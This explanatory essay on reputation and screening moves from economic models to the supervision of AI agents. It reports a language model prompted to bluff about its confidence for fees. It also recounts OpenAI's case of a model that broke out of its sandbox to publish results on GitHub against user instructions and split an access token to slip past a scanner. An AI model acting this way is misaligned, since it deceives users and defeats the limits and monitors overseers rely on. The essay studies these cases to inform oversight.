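An employer who grants tenure gives up most of the value of later checks. In *Reputation and Screening in a Noisy Environment with Irreversible Actions*, Ekmekci and Maestri (2019) ask how much she can learn by waiting before deciding. In each period she either makes the irreversible decision or keeps watching. In their main example, a firm employs a worker on short contracts and wants to offer a permanent one only if the worker is highly skilled. An unskilled worker can appear skilled by making an extra effort.

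Suppose 30% of workers are skilled, and the firm loses three times as much by promoting an unskilled worker as it gains by promoting a skilled one. The firm should promote a worker only if its trust in him is at least 0.75. If both sides are very patient and promotion is attractive enough, one in seven unskilled workers imitates the skilled and the other six don't try, which raises trust in the remaining workers to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7/7) = 0.75. The firm eventually promotes all the remaining workers, and a quarter of its promotions are mistakes. A longer probation would hardly help, because an unskilled worker who has decided to imitate keeps going until he is promoted.

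This differs from the attrition in the chain-store game, where the gain in the next round can make up for the loss from each fight. A worker on probation gets his reward only at the end. If he expected to reach a point where he would be just as happy to give up as to continue, his earlier effort would be wasted, so he would do better never to start. Ekmekci and Maestri conclude that any revelation of the worker's type that matters for payoffs happens almost at once. If the employer sees his effort only with noise, he never reveals his type completely. If she can also irreversibly demote him, screening is not effective at all.

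The workers' types are fixed, which makes the employer's problem easier than it may be in practice. If 2% of skilled workers lost their skill each year, only about 55% of those promoted would still have it after 30 years. Evidence about a worker's present type can't remove that risk, so an employer who can't undo a promotion has to allow for it when she sets her threshold.

### The case for checking less

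Following the threshold means doing nothing most of the time. In the original example, the investor does best to save her $1,000 in five months out of six. More information can also leave observers worse off by weakening incentives. If customers see a full record of noisy results, they eventually learn that a normal firm is normal, and the firm stops trying. Mailath and Samuelson describe a remedy from Ekmekci (2011), in which a ratings agency sees the results but customers see only its latest rating. In one equilibrium, a patient firm then keeps working hard, apart from rare periods of punishment, because customers never learn enough to identify it.

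People may also resent control. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, gave one player 120 points and let him pass any number to a second player, who received double. The second player could first choose to require a minimum. When the minimum she could require was 10 points, first players passed on an average of about 23 points if she left them free and about 17.5 if she imposed it. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment with 476 students and mostly found smaller effects, usually too small to make control counterproductive.

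The people in these experiments knew that someone had chosen to constrain them, and they had no hidden type. The results are a good reason not to single out a trusted partner for suspicion. They are weaker evidence against inspecting people at random, because random selection doesn't reflect how much anyone trusts them. They also give no reason to exempt a machine that has no feelings about being checked.

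### People who supervise reliable automation

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied how people check a machine that is usually right. Participants flew a simple simulator in 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. They were supposed to notice and correct any malfunction the system missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

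After about twenty minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, compared with about four in five for people whose automation varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whatever the automation's reliability.

The threshold predicts the last result if *k* is the attention that a check takes away from other work. The difference between constant and variable automation is harder to explain this way, because even the worst constant system gave people ample reason for doubt. A steady record may have led people to stop expecting change, much like an investor who sets the switch rate to zero, while people who saw changes continued to think more were possible. The experiment did not measure those beliefs.

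Missing a failure does not prove that someone was careless, since even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, therefore measured how much people checked. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the experimenters recorded how much of the information needed to verify it the participants looked at. Participants checked too little, and those who had seen the aid fail a few times in training checked more, but still not always enough.

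Experience on the job offers limited protection against relying too much on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and practice alone did not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, even inexperienced readers gave the correct one about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell to about 20%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82% to about 46%. The radiologists already had the images they needed to correct the rating.

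## From 2025: AI agents of uncertain honesty

The automation in those experiments made mistakes but had no incentive to mislead its users. In the Confidence Game, a model by Arghal and colleagues, an AI agent has that incentive because it earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task.

### Two rounds of delegation

The game has two rounds, and in each the user has a task that she can do herself or delegate to the agent. In their experiment, a completed task is worth $100 to her. Doing it herself always works but costs her $50 in effort. Delegating costs a $10 fee, which she pays even if the agent fails. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 if the task is easy for it and 0.15 if the task is hard, and only the agent knows which it is. It reports high or low confidence before she decides whether to delegate. She sees how well the agent does only if she delegates.

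The user is unsure whether the agent is honest or strategic, and how able it is. An honest agent reports its confidence truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one only 20%. Neither characteristic changes between rounds.

She earns $50 by doing the task herself, so delegating pays if the chance of success is above 0.6. In the last round, a strategic agent has no later fee to protect. If she delegates only after high reports, it always reports high confidence. She should then delegate after a high report if

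P(task is easy) / P(agent is strategic and task is hard) ≥ (0.6 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.6) = 1.8

Arghal and colleagues call the left side the *trust index*. It divides the user's beliefs into regions of distrust and conditional trust, and part of the conditional trust region also allows blind trust. These names describe the user's behavior, whereas "trust" has so far meant only the probability she assigns to the agent being honest.

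| Region | Chance that agent is honest / able | Strategic agent reports | Success after a high report | Success after a low report | User delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional trust | 0.5 / 0.5 | always high | 0.62 | 0.15 | after high reports |
| Distrust | 0.3 / 0.5 | always high | 0.56 | 0.15 | never |
| Blind trust | 0.1 / 0.9 | always low | 0.85 | 0.65 | always |

Blind trust is possible when the user is confident of the agent's ability but not of its honesty. In the example, most reports of low confidence come from strategic agents with easy tasks, so the user ignores these reports and delegates anyway. The agent therefore loses nothing by reporting low confidence. The same beliefs also allow an equilibrium in which the user delegates only after reports of high confidence.

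### Why honest reporting unravels

Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent never adopts a policy of truthful reporting in either round. In the last round, it would always gain by claiming high confidence. The result is less obvious for the first round, because a failure might cost the agent the second fee.

Suppose the user expected strategic agents to be truthful in the first round. A high report would then always mean an easy task, and she would blame any failure on bad luck, which is equally likely for honest and strategic agents. The failure would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not lower her trust. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence and collect $10 at no risk. Schmidt found the same difficulty in the lending game once payments could be lost by accident. In Sobel's model, an opportunist can be truthful early on because a single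 lie would expose him, whereas here a failure would not expose a strategic agent, since honest agents can fail too.

How often the agent bluffs depends on the user's beliefs and on its own patience. If the user gives a probability of 0.9 to both honesty and ability, and expects every strategic agent to bluff, one failure lowers her trust only to 0.75, so she will delegate again. The agent then bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the second round. Arghal and colleagues call such a reputation *robust*.

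If the user's trust is 0.7 and she gives even odds that the agent is able, the reputation is *fragile*, because if strategic agents always bluffed, one failure would lose the agent the second fee. An agent that gives the first round more than 46% of the total weight bluffs every time anyway. A more patient agent bluffs on about 33% of hard tasks. At that rate, a failure leaves the user indifferent about delegating again, and she delegates just often enough to keep the agent indifferent about bluffing. If the first round has a quarter of the weight, she delegates again after 61% of failures. As in the lending game, making the agent more patient changes how often she delegates again after a failure, but not how often it bluffs.

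High trust can thus make a strategic agent less honest. A user whose trust was fixed at 1 would blame every failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without limit.

Strategic agents may also hide easy tasks by reporting low confidence, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. Otherwise, reported high confidence remains the better sign of an easy task, and agents gain nothing by hiding that a task is easy.

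### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested a real system by giving the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they explained the game, stated the user's current beliefs, told the model it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", and asked it to maximize its weighted fees. They also gave the model its true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentives, not from poor self-knowledge. They tried 25 combinations of beliefs and four weights on the first round, with 20 trials for each level of difficulty, or 4,000 trials in all. They used a formula in place of the user and recorded only first-round reports.

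The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. The table compares its bluffing on hard tasks with the equilibrium.

| Weight on the first round | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reputation, predicted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust reputation, observed | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
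| Fragile reputation, predicted | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Fragile reputation, observed | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

The model bluffed as though one failure could always ruin it. It also had to state what it expected to earn from each report, and its answers help explain why. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. Where the second fee was guaranteed whatever happened, it expected to earn less than half of it. The model usually chose the report that was better by its own estimates, so it bluffed less than the theory predicts mainly because it underestimated how much the user trusted it.

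Since the prompt assigned the role, the 56% describes how this model plays a strategic agent. It doesn't show how likely an AI agent is to be one. In terms of Bayes' rule, the experiment supplies a likelihood but no prior. For a user who knows that her agent is able, the measured rates imply these updates from even odds:

| What the user sees | Likelihood ratio for honesty | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
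| Low confidence | 1.97 | 0.66 |
| High confidence, then success | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| High confidence, then failure | 0.56 | 0.36 |

A record of confident reports followed by success is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is honest. The best evidence is an admission of low confidence, which costs the agent its fee.

In a further test, the model had to estimate its chances of correctly answering multiple-choice mathematics questions. The experimenters compared 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions, with one answer in each pair given inside the game and the other outside it. The game raised the model's average confidence from 82% to 86%, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67% for reasons the experimenters could not identify. When the model reported confidence of at least 90%, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. More than half of its confidence reports inside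 the game were exactly 100%.

### What the false reports cost

With an honest agent, the user would gain $25 by delegating each easy task. She loses $45 each time she delegates a hard task after a bluff. Arghal and colleagues combined the measured rates with the model and found that a user who believes every report loses 68% of what she would have gained from honest reporting.

A user who knew how often strategic agents bluff could avoid only 29% of that loss. The other 71% comes from lost information, because agents now give the same high report for both easy and hard tasks, and even a sceptical user cannot tell them apart. When trust is 0.9, the unavoidable share rises to 95%.

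The 68% figure depends partly on the experimenters' assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which they did not run. About two thirds of the loss falls in that round. In the round they measured, the loss works out at about 46% of the possible gain.

If every agent is strategic, a trusting user does better with agents than without them only if at least 64% of them are able. If none are able, she loses more than five times what she would have gained from honest agents. Greater ability reduces the damage, but even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of that gain.

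The theory covers only two rounds, and the experiment tests only one model, which was prompted to seek fees. The theory also assumes that each agent's type stays fixed, which is harder to defend for software that developers keep changing.

### What counts as the type of an AI system

An AI system's behaviour depends on how its developer trained it, the instructions it runs under and the tools it can use. Any of these might count as part of its type. Arghal and colleagues gave the same model the same game with differently worded prompts. When they explained who knew what and then only asked for a report, the model bluffed on 86% of hard tasks. The 56% figure came from a longer prompt, in which they told the model to write down the expected payoffs first. Telling the model it had low ability reduced bluffing by 11 percentage points in the settings they compared, although ability makes no difference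 in the theory.

They point out that a provider could use this sensitivity in either direction, through instructions the user never sees. If the type is the agent's current tendency to bluff, such instructions can change it without her knowledge, much as the government's type in Phelan's model changes without households observing it.

A new version is usually easier to notice, so the user knows when to check again. Suppose her trust is 0.98 and one update in ten makes a trustworthy agent untrustworthy. On the day of an update, her trust should fall to about 0.88 before she has seen the new version do anything. If a check is worthwhile whenever doubt exceeds 0.1, as it was for the investor, she should check that day rather than wait for doubt to build up.

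She could instead define the type as how the system would behave under every instruction and circumstance it might meet. The type of a given version would then stay fixed, but her record would show only the behaviour she had seen. Similarly, the client who had never bought the expensive product could not tell how the firm would treat her if she did. If a system can recognize a test, its good results may show only how it behaves in tests.

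### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a change between versions that the company's tests had missed. The company had given some staff access to a model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its users had told it to post some results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark it was working on had instructions to publish results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

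These failures don't fit neatly into either the honest or the opportunistic type. In the second case, the model openly told the user that it was bypassing the scanner. It was untrustworthy because it pursued its task past the limits set for it, which an observer watching only for deceit could have missed. A long record from the earlier models would not have helped much, because they had given up at the point where this one began to cause trouble.

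OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged the misconduct they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access under monitoring. On July 20, 2026, several weeks later, it said it had seen no serious circumvention since.

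Phelan's households can only wait for good conduct to restore their trust, but a developer can alter the system it distrusts. OpenAI changed both the model and the monitoring, so the clean weeks don't show how the model would behave without the monitor. OpenAI also reported these weeks itself, and they cover only limited access by its own staff.

They provide even less information about other models. OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the threshold it calls critical for cybersecurity.

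### How people supervise coding agents

Most users cannot retrain an agent, but they can decide how closely to watch it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how this changes with experience, using records from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software and running commands on a user's computer. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

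Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the same figures, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some of the change may also reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who distrust it are unlikely to use it 750 times.

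Users can interrupt an agent instead of approving its actions beforehand only if they notice problems in time and can undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that just 0.8% of the actions its models took for outside customers were irreversible. Users still need to review those actions beforehand.

Users may not look closely at what they approve either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless. The company therefore had a research firm slip one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

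Trust that grew with each harmless request would produce this decline, but so would boredom. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may do better with their own code.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers caught only six commands that it missed. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. But the steady rate in long sessions suggests an advantage to a checker whose scrutiny doesn't depend on the agent's recent record.

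*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said this. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less and did not compensate with other safeguards. However, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

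Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely. All these answers are self-reported, and the survey cannot establish cause.

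An agent's long good record consists mostly of routine commands, so it may not justify reviewing less. It is weak evidence about the rare command that could do serious harm, just as truthful advice in weeks when little is at stake is weak evidence about advice when the stakes are high.

### An agent with no stake in its reputation

The threat of losing trust restrains an informed player only if he values his future reputation. In the Confidence Game experiment, the prompt told the model to care about the second round. Without such an instruction, a system may give later rounds no weight. If it still gains from being used now, the theory predicts that it will bluff on every hard task as long as the user delegates after high reports, even if she threatens to stop.

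By contrast, a system with no interest in being used has no reason to imitate an honest agent, so its record is ordinary evidence, like the record of a seller whose products fail at a fixed rate. The user can learn more from its good behaviour than from a calculating player's, even though her distrust doesn't punish it. If she doesn't know which kind of system she has, she cannot tell how much its record proves. A system can also want to be used without anyone having designed it to. Arghal and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can produce manipulative and flattering behaviour.

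The developer, by contrast, clearly has future earnings to protect. It makes money when people use its systems, and it decides how much to invest in making them reliable, so models of firms that choose their quality suit it better than they suit the agent. The developer also sees far more of the agent's conduct than any one user does, so it too is an informed player, and its reports are signals. OpenAI's account of its own model's failures is more persuasive than a claim of success would have been, for the same reason that an admission of low confidence is good evidence of an agent's honesty. But the account was not entirely voluntary, because outsiders had already seen the results that the model published on GitHub.
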